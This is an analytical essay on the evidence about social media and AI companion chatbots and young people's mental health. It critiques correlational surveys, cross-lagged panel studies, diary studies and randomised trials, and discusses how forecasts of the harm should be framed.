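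Haidt also imagines an extreme case in which social media harms only girls who become addicted to Instagram early in puberty, and leaves all of them with lasting anxiety and depression. He argues that most studies would then find no correlation, because they survey older students about their current use. That seems too strong, since many of those girls would presumably still be heavy users at sixteen. But current use would be a poor measure of the early addiction that had harmed them, so the correlation would understate the harm.

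If the harm is spread evenly, a forecaster should expect slightly lower average mood and few serious cases. If it is concentrated, hospitals and courts may see serious cases while the average results still look reassuring.

The best policy also depends on how the harm is spread. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that slightly lowering a whole population's risk can prevent more disease than treating the few people at highest risk. *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* applies his argument to young people's mental health. The argument suits evenly spread harm, where a safer default setting for everyone would do more than a search for victims. Rose also saw that everyone bears the side effects of such a measure, while each person has only a small chance of benefiting. *Combating Disease Mongering* says later readers forgot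 this drawback. When 5% of users suffer all the harm, a general ban takes the product away from nineteen unharmed users for every one it protects, so it makes more sense to look for the harmed users first.

### Potatoes, glasses and arrests

To put their result in context, Orben and Przybylski ran the same analyses on other things in the surveys. In the CDC's data, the negative association between eating potatoes and wellbeing was 0.86 times as strong as the one for technology use. In the British study, the association for wearing glasses was 1.45 times as strong. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*, called these associations negative effects, although nobody had shown that eating potatoes affects mood.

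The comparison shows that associations of this size turn up in large surveys between things with no obvious causal link. A correlation of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that technology does harm, but it is also weak evidence that technology is safe, as other rows of the same table show. Among the British teenagers, technology use had about as strong an association with low wellbeing as binge drinking or being arrested, so the same data could equally have been used to claim that screens are as bad as getting arrested. In Monitoring the Future, listening to music had a negative association about 33 times as strong as technology's.

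A correlation depends on how many people are in a group as well as on how much they differ from everyone else. Suppose that 2% of the British teenagers had been arrested and a third wore glasses. The correlations with lower wellbeing are 0.041 for arrests and 0.061 for glasses, so glasses look worse. But the gap in wellbeing between teenagers who had been arrested and those who hadn't is 0.29 standard deviations, while the gap for glasses is only 0.13.

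Haidt rejects the potatoes comparison mainly because it lumps all screens and both sexes together. He puts the correlation for girls and social media at 0.15 to 0.20 and says the right comparisons are binge drinking and marijuana. *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health* reports stronger associations for girls' social media use than for sexual assault or hard drugs. Haidt is right about the lumping, but the comparison with sexual assault has the same flaw as the potatoes comparison. Far more girls use social media than have been assaulted, so assault can have the smaller correlation even if it does each victim much more damage.

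### Errors in what teenagers report

Most surveys ask teenagers how many hours a day they spend on something, but few people know the answer. Haidt compares this to guessing girls' heights from 30 yards away. Such random errors shrink a correlation. If reported hours have a correlation of 0.5 with real hours, and questionnaire answers have a correlation of 0.9 with real mood, then a true correlation of 0.15 will appear as about 0.07 (0.15 × 0.5 × 0.9).

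The errors may not be random, though. With a correlation of 0.5 between reported and real hours, three quarters of the variation in the reports is error. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their hours a little, so that the error has a correlation of −0.07 with mood, reported use would have a correlation of −0.06 with mood even if real use had none. A published correlation of −0.06 could therefore come from a true correlation of −0.13 weakened by random error, or from biased reporting with no true correlation, and a bigger survey of the same kind wouldn't show which.

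With chat logs, researchers don't have to rely on guesses about hours of use. Haidt complains that researchers need to know what girls see and do on the platforms, and that only the companies have that information. For AI companions, researchers could get nearly all of it from the logs of text conversations, if companies or users shared them. Researchers would still have to ask users how lonely they are.

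### Do small effects add up?

Funder and Ozer think a correlation of 0.05 can matter a good deal if the effect repeats. They cite the psychologist Robert Abelson, who found a correlation of only 0.056 between a baseball player's batting skill and the result of a single turn at bat. A typical major league player bats about 550 times a season, so the difference between a good batter and a poor one is worth millions of dollars in salary. Similarly, if a student's friendliness improves each of her 20 daily conversations by such a small amount, it should noticeably affect her popularity within a month.

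A boy who talks to an AI companion every night has hundreds of conversations a year, much as a baseball player has hundreds of turns at bat. If each conversation made him slightly less likely to ring a friend, he might see much less of his friends by the summer. But Abelson's correlation is for a single turn at bat, while surveys measure teenagers' usual habits and how they feel after months or years of them. A survey correlation is more like one between skill and a whole season's results, so it already includes whatever has accumulated so far. The baseball argument is therefore a good reason to take a small effect in a short experiment seriously, but it doesn't justify multiplying a correlation from a survey.

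Small effects can also fade. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, including Orben and Przybylski, point out that people get used to things, push back against them, or return to their usual level of happiness after a change. They looked at 48 papers that cited a well-known defence of small effects. Of these, 31 used it to argue that some effect mattered, and none considered arguments that it might not. They want researchers to say which mechanisms will strengthen an effect outside the study, which will weaken it, and why one set should outweigh the other. They ask the same of anyone who calls an effect unimportant, and the potatoes comparison doesn't meet that standard.

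Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) are more sceptical in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science*. In a large enough dataset, almost everything is correlated with everything else, and they cite an estimate that these background correlations, known as "crud", reach 0.10 in some areas of psychology. If they are that high for screens and mood, most of the correlations in the 2019 study cannot be distinguished from crud, though Haidt's figures for girls can be.

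They also object to a favourite medical example, the correlation of 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack. That correlation is small because most people in the trial would never have had a heart attack anyway, just as bulletproof vests would barely correlate with survival across a whole population because hardly anyone gets shot. Psychologists testing a treatment for depression recruit depressed people, so a small effect in their trials really is small. This is a fair point about treatment trials, but surveys of ordinary teenagers are closer to the aspirin case, because most of those teenagers were never near a clinical threshold.

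Both sides agree that small effects need precise estimates. Funder and Ozer calculate that a study needs about 1,500 people to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero, which is more than the 1,131 in the Character.AI survey.

### What a forecast about AI companions should state

A forecast that AI companions will make teenagers 0.05 standard deviations more depressed is poor even if it turns out to be right, because it fits four rows of the table and a regulator would want to know which one applies. A better forecast would also specify the affected group, the threshold and the spread of effects. The group might be Americans aged 13 to 17 who confide in a chatbot at least once a week, compared with similar teenagers who have no access to one for a year.

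The spread of effects across users is the hardest part to check, because we can't observe the same teenager over the same year both with and without a companion. Forecasters can get around this by using two thresholds, such as a moderate one that 10% of the group would pass without companions and a severe one that 2% would pass. If companions make every user 0.05 standard deviations worse, the shares rise to 10.9% and 2.3%. If they make a random 5% of users a full standard deviation worse, the shares rise to 11.4% and 2.6%. The average effect is the same in both cases, but the increase at the severe threshold is more than twice as large in the second.

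The last row of the table may be the most relevant to AI companions, because a product that comforts most of its users could still do serious harm to a few. A forecaster who predicted no average effect would be correct in that case but would miss the additional 140,000 teenagers above the threshold. That figure assumes every teenager uses a companion. If only a third do, as in Gallup's survey, and the others are unaffected, it falls to about 45,000.

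## Studies that follow the same people over time

A single survey can't show whether screen use or sadness came first. Researchers can get better evidence by questioning the same teenagers again a year later. They can take teenagers who were equally sad at the start and check whether the heavier users became sadder than the rest. They can also compare each teenager with himself or herself, checking whether unusually low mood followed a year of unusually heavy use.

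A girl might go online to get away from an unhappy home. If researchers compare her with her classmates, phones will look more harmful than they are. They can instead compare her with herself in years when she used her phone less. If her home was just as unhappy in those years, it can't explain any change in her mood.

### How a cross-lagged model works

The usual tool for this is a cross-lagged model. In its simplest form it is a pair of equations:

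- later symptoms = a × earlier symptoms + b × earlier use
- later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier symptoms

If the coefficient b is positive, heavier users ended up with more symptoms than lighter users who had started out with the same level of symptoms. If d is positive, people with more symptoms went on to use the technology more. Both can be positive at once, which would be a vicious circle.

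This version still compares people with one another. A refinement, the random-intercept model, first subtracts each person's usual level, which requires at least three rounds of the survey, or waves. If Maya spends 2, 5 and 2 hours a day on social media in three successive autumns, her average is 3, so she is one hour below it, then two above, then one below. If her symptoms rise above their usual level in the third autumn, that counts towards b, because the rise came a year after her heaviest use. If they were above that level in the first autumn, before the heavy use, that counts towards d.

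Subtracting people's usual levels removes stable confounders, but it also removes any harm that stays constant. If Beth spends six hours a day on social media every autumn, she is never above or below her usual level, so her answers add nothing to the estimate of b. If those six hours have been making her miserable all along, the model includes the misery in her usual level of wellbeing.

The model can also miss effects that come and go between waves. Platformer gives the hypothetical example of a teenager who spends the spring comparing herself with people online, unfollows some accounts and feels better by the autumn survey. Confounders that change over time are another problem. If a boy's parents separate in August, he may go online more that autumn and still be unhappy the following autumn, and the model would treat his unhappiness as an effect of the extra hours. People also drop out.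 If those who leave had different experiences that year from those who stay, the results may hold only for those who stay.

### Manchester and Melbourne

The British study that people argued over in January 2026 used the random-intercept model. In *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other*, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) analysed surveys of 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester from the autumns of 2021, 2022 and 2023. The pupils, who were about twelve and a half at the start, reported their hours on social media on a normal weekday and answered ten questions about worry and low mood.

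Pupils who usually spent more time on social media also usually had more symptoms, with a correlation of 0.27 for girls and 0.12 for boys. But when a pupil's use rose above its usual level, symptoms did not rise a year later. The standardised coefficient was −0.006 for girls. For boys it was −0.034 over the first year and −0.001 over the second. None of these was distinguishable from zero. Symptoms didn't predict later use either.

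These estimates are precise. For girls, the 95% interval for an extra hour a day runs from −0.009 to +0.006 points, on a symptom scale with a standard deviation of about 0.42. Even if the true effect were at the harmful end of that interval, three extra hours a day would raise symptoms by only about 0.04 standard deviations a year later.

The headlines left out that when a girl was online more than usual for her in a given autumn, she also tended to feel worse than usual that autumn. The correlation was 0.20 in the first wave, 0.09 in the second and 0.04 in the third, and the last could have been chance. For boys it was about 0.07 throughout. A fast effect of social media on mood could explain this pattern, but so could a fast effect of sadness on social media use, and the model can't separate them.

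Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, report a more worrying result from Melbourne. Their 1,195 participants had answered yearly surveys since they were about nine. For each year of age from 12 to 18, the researchers estimated how many participants would have high depressive symptoms a year later if they all used social media for more than two hours a day, and how many would if they all used it for less than one hour.

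The difference was 6.3 in every 100 (interval 2.7 to 9.9), a rise from roughly 22% to 28%. It was largest at ages 12 and 13, at 10.8 in every 100 for girls (2.7 to 18.9) and 7.2 for boys (0.7 to 13.7). The pattern was similar for poor wellbeing, but the results for anxiety and self-harm were unclear when the researchers combined all ages and both sexes.

Vijayakumar and colleagues could also avoid controlling for the effects of social media use, which is hard with a single survey. They adjusted for parental support, bullying, sleep, exercise and mental health measured a year before the use in question, so that use couldn't have caused them. Teenagers might still become depressed between two surveys and go online more as a result, so the researchers also tried adjusting for mental health in the same year as the use. This barely changed the results.

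### Why the two results differ

The main reason is probably that the Melbourne researchers compared steady heavy users with steady light users and also looked at people whose habits had changed, while the Manchester model used only changes in people's habits. Vijayakumar and colleagues argue that comparisons between people are easier to turn into policy.

The results for girls can be compared as correlations. In Manchester, the plain correlation between a girl's use in the first wave and her symptoms a year later was 0.16. The Melbourne estimate for girls of all ages is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.09, if the heavy and light groups are equally large. The Manchester estimate from changes within each girl is about zero. So the association shrinks by nearly half when researchers adjust for what they measured a year earlier, and disappears when they remove every stable difference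 between girls, measured or not. The Melbourne figure is probably too high, because no survey measures every confounder, and the within-girl Manchester figure is too low if much of the harm comes from years of steady use.

It may also matter that the Melbourne participants were 12 and 13 in the mid-2010s, before TikTok, and that 79% of them had at least one missing answer, which the researchers filled in statistically. Comparing people with themselves doesn't always produce a null result. Vijayakumar and colleagues cite earlier British work by Orben and others, in which girls aged 11 to 13 who increased their use were less satisfied with life a year later. That fits the age pattern in Melbourne and the same-autumn correlations in Manchester, which were strongest in the youngest girls.

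Two of the Manchester researchers went further in an article for the public, *New large study finds little evidence* (Cheng and Humphrey, 2026). They wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. Their study only weakly supports that claim, because a ban would take away Beth's six hours a day, a kind of use that the model can't evaluate.

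### A hundred evenings in the Netherlands

Surveys can also be much closer together. Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, sent 479 Dutch teenagers aged 14 to 18 a short questionnaire every evening for 100 days in early 2023. The teenagers looked up how long they had spent on their three main platforms, then rated from 0 to 100 how happy, how satisfied with themselves and how close to their friends they had felt. They returned 44,211 questionnaires.

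On days when participants used social media more than usual, they felt slightly worse than usual. The average coefficients were −0.08 for happiness, −0.09 for self-esteem and −0.06 for closeness to friends. Roughly converted, an extra hour and a half on social media was associated with a happiness score about one point lower out of 100. The results for individual platforms varied much more.

| Platform | Happiness | Self-esteem | Closeness to friends |
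|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Averaging the results for all five platforms would hide the difference between platforms for watching and platforms for talking to friends. Van der Wal and colleagues think this may be why earlier studies found less harm, since some of them combined Instagram with Snapchat and WhatsApp.

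But the teenagers reported their use and their mood on the same evening, so the study, like a one-off survey, can't easily show which affected the other, even with a hundred evenings of reports. A boy whose friends are all busy on Saturday may watch YouTube for four hours because he already feels left out. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, makes the same point about WhatsApp, where teenagers may chat more on days when they already feel close to their friends. He also notes that the study's paper calls it descriptive in a footnote, but in the main text calls social media a contributor to mental health problems in most adolescents.

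That last claim is based on a separate coefficient that Van der Wal and colleagues estimated for each teenager, which they called negative if it was below −0.05. By that rule, 64% had a negative effect on happiness, 24% had none and 11% had a positive one. These shares are less reliable than they look. With about 92 evenings per person, chance alone can easily move one teenager's correlation by 0.10, twice the cut-off. Models of this kind reduce this noise by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average, which here was −0.08. That pull alone would put many teenagers below −0.05.

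Earlier counts were very different. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) surveyed Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling, 46% felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The effect on an individual may not last, either. *Changing or stable?* compared two three-week studies six months apart, with a COVID lockdown in between, and found that the effects had changed for about half to two thirds of the adolescents. A school that classified its pupils as harmed or unharmed might therefore need to reassess them after six months.

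The Dutch and Manchester results may be compatible. Suppose that heavier use lowers mood by 0.08 standard deviations straight away, and that the effect ends when the heavier use ends. In Manchester, when a girl's use rose above her usual hours, about a quarter of the excess remained the next autumn. The yearly model would then show a drop of only 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, which is within its interval for girls, since that extends to about 0.03. So the Manchester study would probably have missed an effect of the size found in the Netherlands, even with 25,629 pupils.

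### Loneliness and chatbots over twelve months

There are far fewer studies of this kind on AI companions. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study had four waves, four months apart, and that participants were 40 years old on average. It also reports that in each wave, 26% to 30% of participants had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

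Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. On the single question, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more also felt more isolated four months later. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

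A significant result for one measure and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the two effects differ, so these results don't establish that chatbots make people feel isolated without damaging their relationships, though that could be true. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, which leaves less change for chatbot use to predict. A single question is more sensitive to change, including temporary changes such as a bad week. Loneliness predicted later chatbot use with both measures, so that is the safer finding. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

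They also checked some confounders that change over time, such as break-ups, which could make someone lonely and lead them to use a chatbot. Hedrih reports that people tended to feel less connected four months after a break-up but didn't use chatbots more. Break-ups are therefore unlikely to explain the link, though many smaller events that nobody asked about might.

### A year on Character.AI

The other study, *Living with AI Companions*, is a follow-up to the survey of adult Character.AI users, by many of the same researchers. Between September 2024 and September 2025, 1,182 people answered a first survey, and 439 of them answered a second about a year after their first. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

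People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later, and more likely to be confiding in it and using it for companionship. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. Some people therefore probably come to use chatbots for companionship without having looked for it, so a forecaster who counts only those who sign up for companionship will underestimate how many eventually use chatbots that way.

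The results for wellbeing are less clear. Intensity of use in the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing in the second (coefficient −0.03, interval −0.13 to 0.06). The researchers then looked for an indirect association through later intensity. People one standard deviation higher in intensity at the start scored 0.42 higher in intensity a year later, and each standard deviation of *later* intensity was associated with wellbeing 0.08 lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.03. The same calculation gives −0.02 for confiding and −0.02 for companionship as people described it in their own words. For companionship as a stated reason for using chatbots, the result was −0.01 and could have been due to chance.

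A second calculation concerns displacement, the idea that time with a companion replaces time with people. Each additional standard deviation of later intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time with other people, and each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with wellbeing 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two associations again gives about −0.02.

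Both calculations are weak because the steps that matter come from the same survey. People reported their later use, time in person and later wellbeing on one day, a year after the start. If a man's closest friend moved away in the spring, he might see fewer people, chat more with his AI companion and be less happy by the autumn. His answers would fit the displacement account even though his friend's move had caused all three changes. The first survey didn't ask about time in person, so the researchers know that heavier users saw less of other people, but not whether they had ever seen more of them.

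The researchers tested the timing problem by simulation, replacing later use with a blend of earlier and later use. The association between use and wellbeing stayed negative in every version, which they take as a sign that it is robust. But it shrank as they gave more weight to the earlier survey. Either a fast effect of companions on wellbeing or unhappy people turning to companions would produce that pattern.

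The study also lost 63% of its sample, mostly because people had stopped using Prolific, the site that recruited them. At the start, the people who dropped out had been happier and had used Character.AI more intensively than those who stayed. The average life satisfaction in the first survey, 4.99 out of 7, includes these happier people, so the lower average of 4.41 in the second survey doesn't by itself show that people became less happy.

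The dropout could also distort the main result. Happy, heavy users were especially likely to drop out, and if they stayed happy, the association between heavy use and low wellbeing would be weaker in the full group than among those who returned. If some of them left because their lives had got much worse, it might be stronger. The researchers estimated each person's chance of returning and corrected for it. This correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel. The best one available was the number of Prolific tasks each person had completed before, but people who complete many paid surveys may well differ in wellbeing too.

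### How the two literatures compare

The year-to-year coefficients for Character.AI and for social media in Manchester are about equally small. The Character.AI estimate is −0.03, where the minus sign means lower wellbeing. The Manchester estimates are between zero and −0.03, and there a minus sign means fewer symptoms. But the Manchester study had 58 times as many people, and the Character.AI interval is wide enough to include either a small benefit or a harm larger than the average effect in the Dutch diaries.

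Reverse causation appears in both literatures, and Folk and Dunn's results suggest it is strong for companions. The evidence for social media is mixed. Symptoms didn't predict later hours of use in Manchester, but *Bidirectional associations of problematic social media use and problematic gaming* (Todorovic, 2025) suggests that emotional problems may be a risk factor for later problematic use in girls.

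Only one test of displacement has checked whether more of one activity is followed by less of another, and it did not involve AI companions. In Manchester, girls who played video games more than usual in the second year spent less time on social media in the third, with a coefficient of −0.08. Cheng and Humphrey think the two activities compete for the same free time. But the pattern did not appear between the first and second years, or in boys. To test displacement by AI companions, researchers would have to ask about time with friends in every wave.

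The biggest difference is age. Both companion studies are of adults, with average ages of about 40 and 30. In Melbourne, the effects were largest at 12 and 13. If the same is true of companions, these studies could miss most of the harm. It may not be, because a chatbot has no audience of classmates, but a forecaster should still allow for a wider range of effects in teenagers than in these adults.

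The first yearly study of teenagers and companions will probably report a cross-lagged coefficient between −0.10 and 0.10, because nearly all the estimates so far are that small. That result alone should barely change anyone's forecast, since the method would miss both a fast effect and the harm from steady use. Collecting data every few weeks would help detect a fast effect. To detect harm from steady use, researchers need to start with children who have never used a companion and see what happens when they begin. The Melbourne researchers had so few non-users that they had to combine them with people who used social media for up to an hour a day. Researchers may not have much time to avoid the same problem with companions, because a 2025 survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* found that about three quarters of American teenagers had already tried one.

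## Randomised experiments on individual users

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who uses a technology and who goes without it. The lottery doesn't depend on how lonely people are or how well their parents get on, so in a large trial the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If one group then ends up lonelier by more than chance would explain, the difference can't be due to unhappy homes or to lonely people's habit of going online more.

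Random assignment still leaves a lot uncertain. Volunteers may differ from people who would never volunteer, and some drop out or don't follow the trial's rules. A six-week trial can't detect harm that takes three years to appear, and a trial that changes one person's habits can't show what would happen if all their friends changed too. The result also depends on what the comparison group does in the meantime, which has mattered a great deal in trials of AI companions.

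### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

The largest trial of quitting social media took place just before the 2020 US presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for the first week only. Both groups were therefore offered money to quit, and the trial compares quitting for six weeks with quitting for one.

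Participants reported before and after the experiment how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. On an index combining these answers, the average improvement was 0.060 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.041 for leaving Instagram. An improvement of this size is equivalent to about four in every hundred people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

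Some people accepted the offer but still logged in. On a typical day, 15% to 20% of the six-week group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the comparison group. Allcott and colleagues correct for this by dividing the raw difference between the groups by the share of use that the payment removed. For Facebook that share was 87%, so a raw difference of about 0.052 becomes 0.060. The corrected figure is the effect of giving up Facebook completely, for people who will do so for $150.

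The trial was mainly about politics, and mood was one of 61 outcomes, so a few results were likely to look significant by chance. Allcott and colleagues therefore also report q-values. A q-value is roughly the share of false findings to expect if you accept every result at least as strong as that one. The Facebook result had a q-value of 0.002. The Instagram result would have been significant as a single test (p = 0.016), but its q-value was 0.139, well above the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance.

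A reader who picks the Instagram result out of 61 because it looks interesting should use the q-value, but someone who only ever wanted to know about mood has less reason to correct it for tests about voting.

The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations (p = 0.002). In every other group it was less than half as large and could have been chance. For Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger ones. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the main text of their paper reports 22 subgroup estimates. Multiplying the p-value by 22, the strictest correction, gives 0.044 for the young women, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. But a direct test of whether the Instagram effect differed across the four age and sex groups gave p = 0.062. The result for young women is somewhat more credible because critics of Instagram had worried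 about them for years before this analysis, and a fluke could have turned up in any group.

Participants also let the researchers track their phones, which showed that most of the time they saved went to other apps. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it but about as long on their phones as before. The Instagram trial therefore mostly compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and provides very little evidence about screen use in general.

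Allcott and colleagues then tried to reproduce their results without the lottery, by comparing heavy users with light ones and by following individuals over time. Both methods were biased in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. The year-long studies of AI companions use the same methods with far fewer people, so their estimates may also be unreliable.

The trial has its own selection problem. Meta showed the invitation to 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the results to match Facebook's users on characteristics such as race, education and party, but they couldn't adjust for whatever makes a person willing to quit for money.

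### Smaller trials and the argument over them

Smaller trials tend to find larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials with 1,491 participants in total. Cutting down or quitting reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (interval 0.10 to 0.41), about four times the Facebook effect of 0.06. If 10% of a group are above the threshold for depression, an improvement of 0.25 standard deviations lowers that share to 6.3%, while an improvement of 0.06 lowers it only to 9.0%.

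Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and both extremes came from trials with about 150 people or fewer. The average, weighted towards the more precise trials, was 0.11.

Part of the gap is probably publication bias. With 75 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.32 standard deviations to be significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small trials they publish will exaggerate the effect. May and colleagues corrected for this, but they had only ten trials to work with. Some of the gap may also be real. People who give up all social media can't just switch from Instagram to TikTok, and in most trials the comparison group doesn't take a week off social media. May and colleagues estimate that 47% of the variation between their trials reflects real differences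 in effect, so 0.25 is an average of effects that differ between trials.

*Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes research on social media "detoxes" as mixed. Haidt and Rausch argue that it is less mixed than it looks, because trials reporting no improvement do show one for depression when the results are "unblended", meaning that depression is analysed separately. This makes sense in principle, since leaving Instagram could make a student less depressed but lonelier, and the two effects would cancel out in an average.

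In the largest trial, though, the effect was smaller when depression was considered on its own. Leaving Facebook improved happiness by 0.064 standard deviations but depression by only 0.039. Leaving Instagram improved depression by 0.026, which could easily have been chance. The overall Instagram effect was larger when young women were analysed separately.

Researchers can also divide the trials by length. *Causal effects of social media use*, a report on a trial with heavy users, cites a meta-analysis in which the benefits appeared only after two weeks or more. That is plausible, since a trial of a two-day break might mostly measure irritation. But someone who can choose the outcome, the length and the sex of the participants after seeing the data has many chances to find a benefit, which is the problem that specification curves were meant to solve. Only two of the seven earlier trials had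 an analysis plan written in advance. Reducing social media use probably improves mood a little on average, and a forecaster who wants one number for adults should choose one much closer to 0.06 than to 0.25.

### Trials that introduce people to AI companions

Most companion trials run in the opposite direction. The researchers ask people to start talking to a chatbot and see what happens.

The first results were encouraging. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues had about 700 people either talk to a companion or join a control group. Immediately afterwards, the companion group averaged 25.6 on a loneliness measure, compared with 36.9 for the control group, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports that the conversations in this research lasted 15 minutes.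 It also reports that a chatbot told to be useless had no effect, one told to be helpful had a small effect, and one told to be helpful, warm and cheerful had the largest.

People who talked to a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each conversation, but the relief did not build up over the week. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), describes the relief as acute and not durable.

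*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a two-week experiment on 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Each day, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam's users felt better immediately after chatting but ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal.

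Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a model that is now long out of date, but a newer companion might not do better. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam already showed more empathy than the human partners did. Sam's users may have lacked the chance to return that empathy or to make a friend. A third of the students with human partners swapped contact details at the end. De Freitas reasonably objects that these pairs had met briefly in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little loneliness for any companion to relieve.

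*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, which was measured by a questionnaire about belonging and relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game group on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

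Neither trial was likely to detect a small effect. Guingrich and Graziano, with 155 people finishing, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. Li, which compared two groups of about 100, had the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.40. If Replika had an effect as large as May and colleagues' estimate for quitting social media, the word games trial would probably have missed it.

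OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomised whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of use but can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. Loneliness fell very slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues point out that this could have been due to the holidays or the time of year.

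The first version of the paper reported small differences between the groups, with voice users a little less lonely than text users. It adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, but the assigned condition had affected that time. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text for 4.4. Adjusting for something that random assignment affected can reintroduce the bias that randomisation removed. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. It also reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this usage wasn't randomised, and lonely people may have talked for longer.

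In the largest trial, conducted in France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the sample was 12,365 adults and that participants still enjoyed the conversations. A trial that large can detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be small.

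### Why the comparison group matters

The table puts these results side by side. It leaves out the trial by Fang and colleagues because everyone in it used a chatbot.

| Trial | Length of use | Compared with | Loneliness of the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One conversation | Doing nothing, YouTube or journaling | Lower |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One conversation | Talking to a human stranger | About the same |
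| Li | 2 weeks | One-sentence journal | About the same |
| Li | 2 weeks | Texting a fellow student | Higher |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Carrying on as usual | Higher |

A company could cite the randomised trial in the first row and a campaigner the one in the last, but the two trials used different comparison groups. The comparison group in the first row waited for a few minutes, while the one in the last row carried on with ordinary life for four weeks, including dinners and phone calls. A companion is much more likely to outperform a few minutes of waiting than four weeks of ordinary life.

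Word games take up the same ten minutes a day as Replika, so comparing the two hides any harm Replika does by using up time people would have spent with friends. Suppose that talking to a companion lowers loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, but that the time it takes from friends raises loneliness by 0.15. Companion users would end up 0.05 lonelier than people who carried on as usual, but 0.10 less lonely than people who spent the same time on word games. If texting a peer took the same time from friends but lowered loneliness by 0.30, companion users would end up 0.20 lonelier than people who texted. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same companion could look helpful or harmful depending on the comparison.

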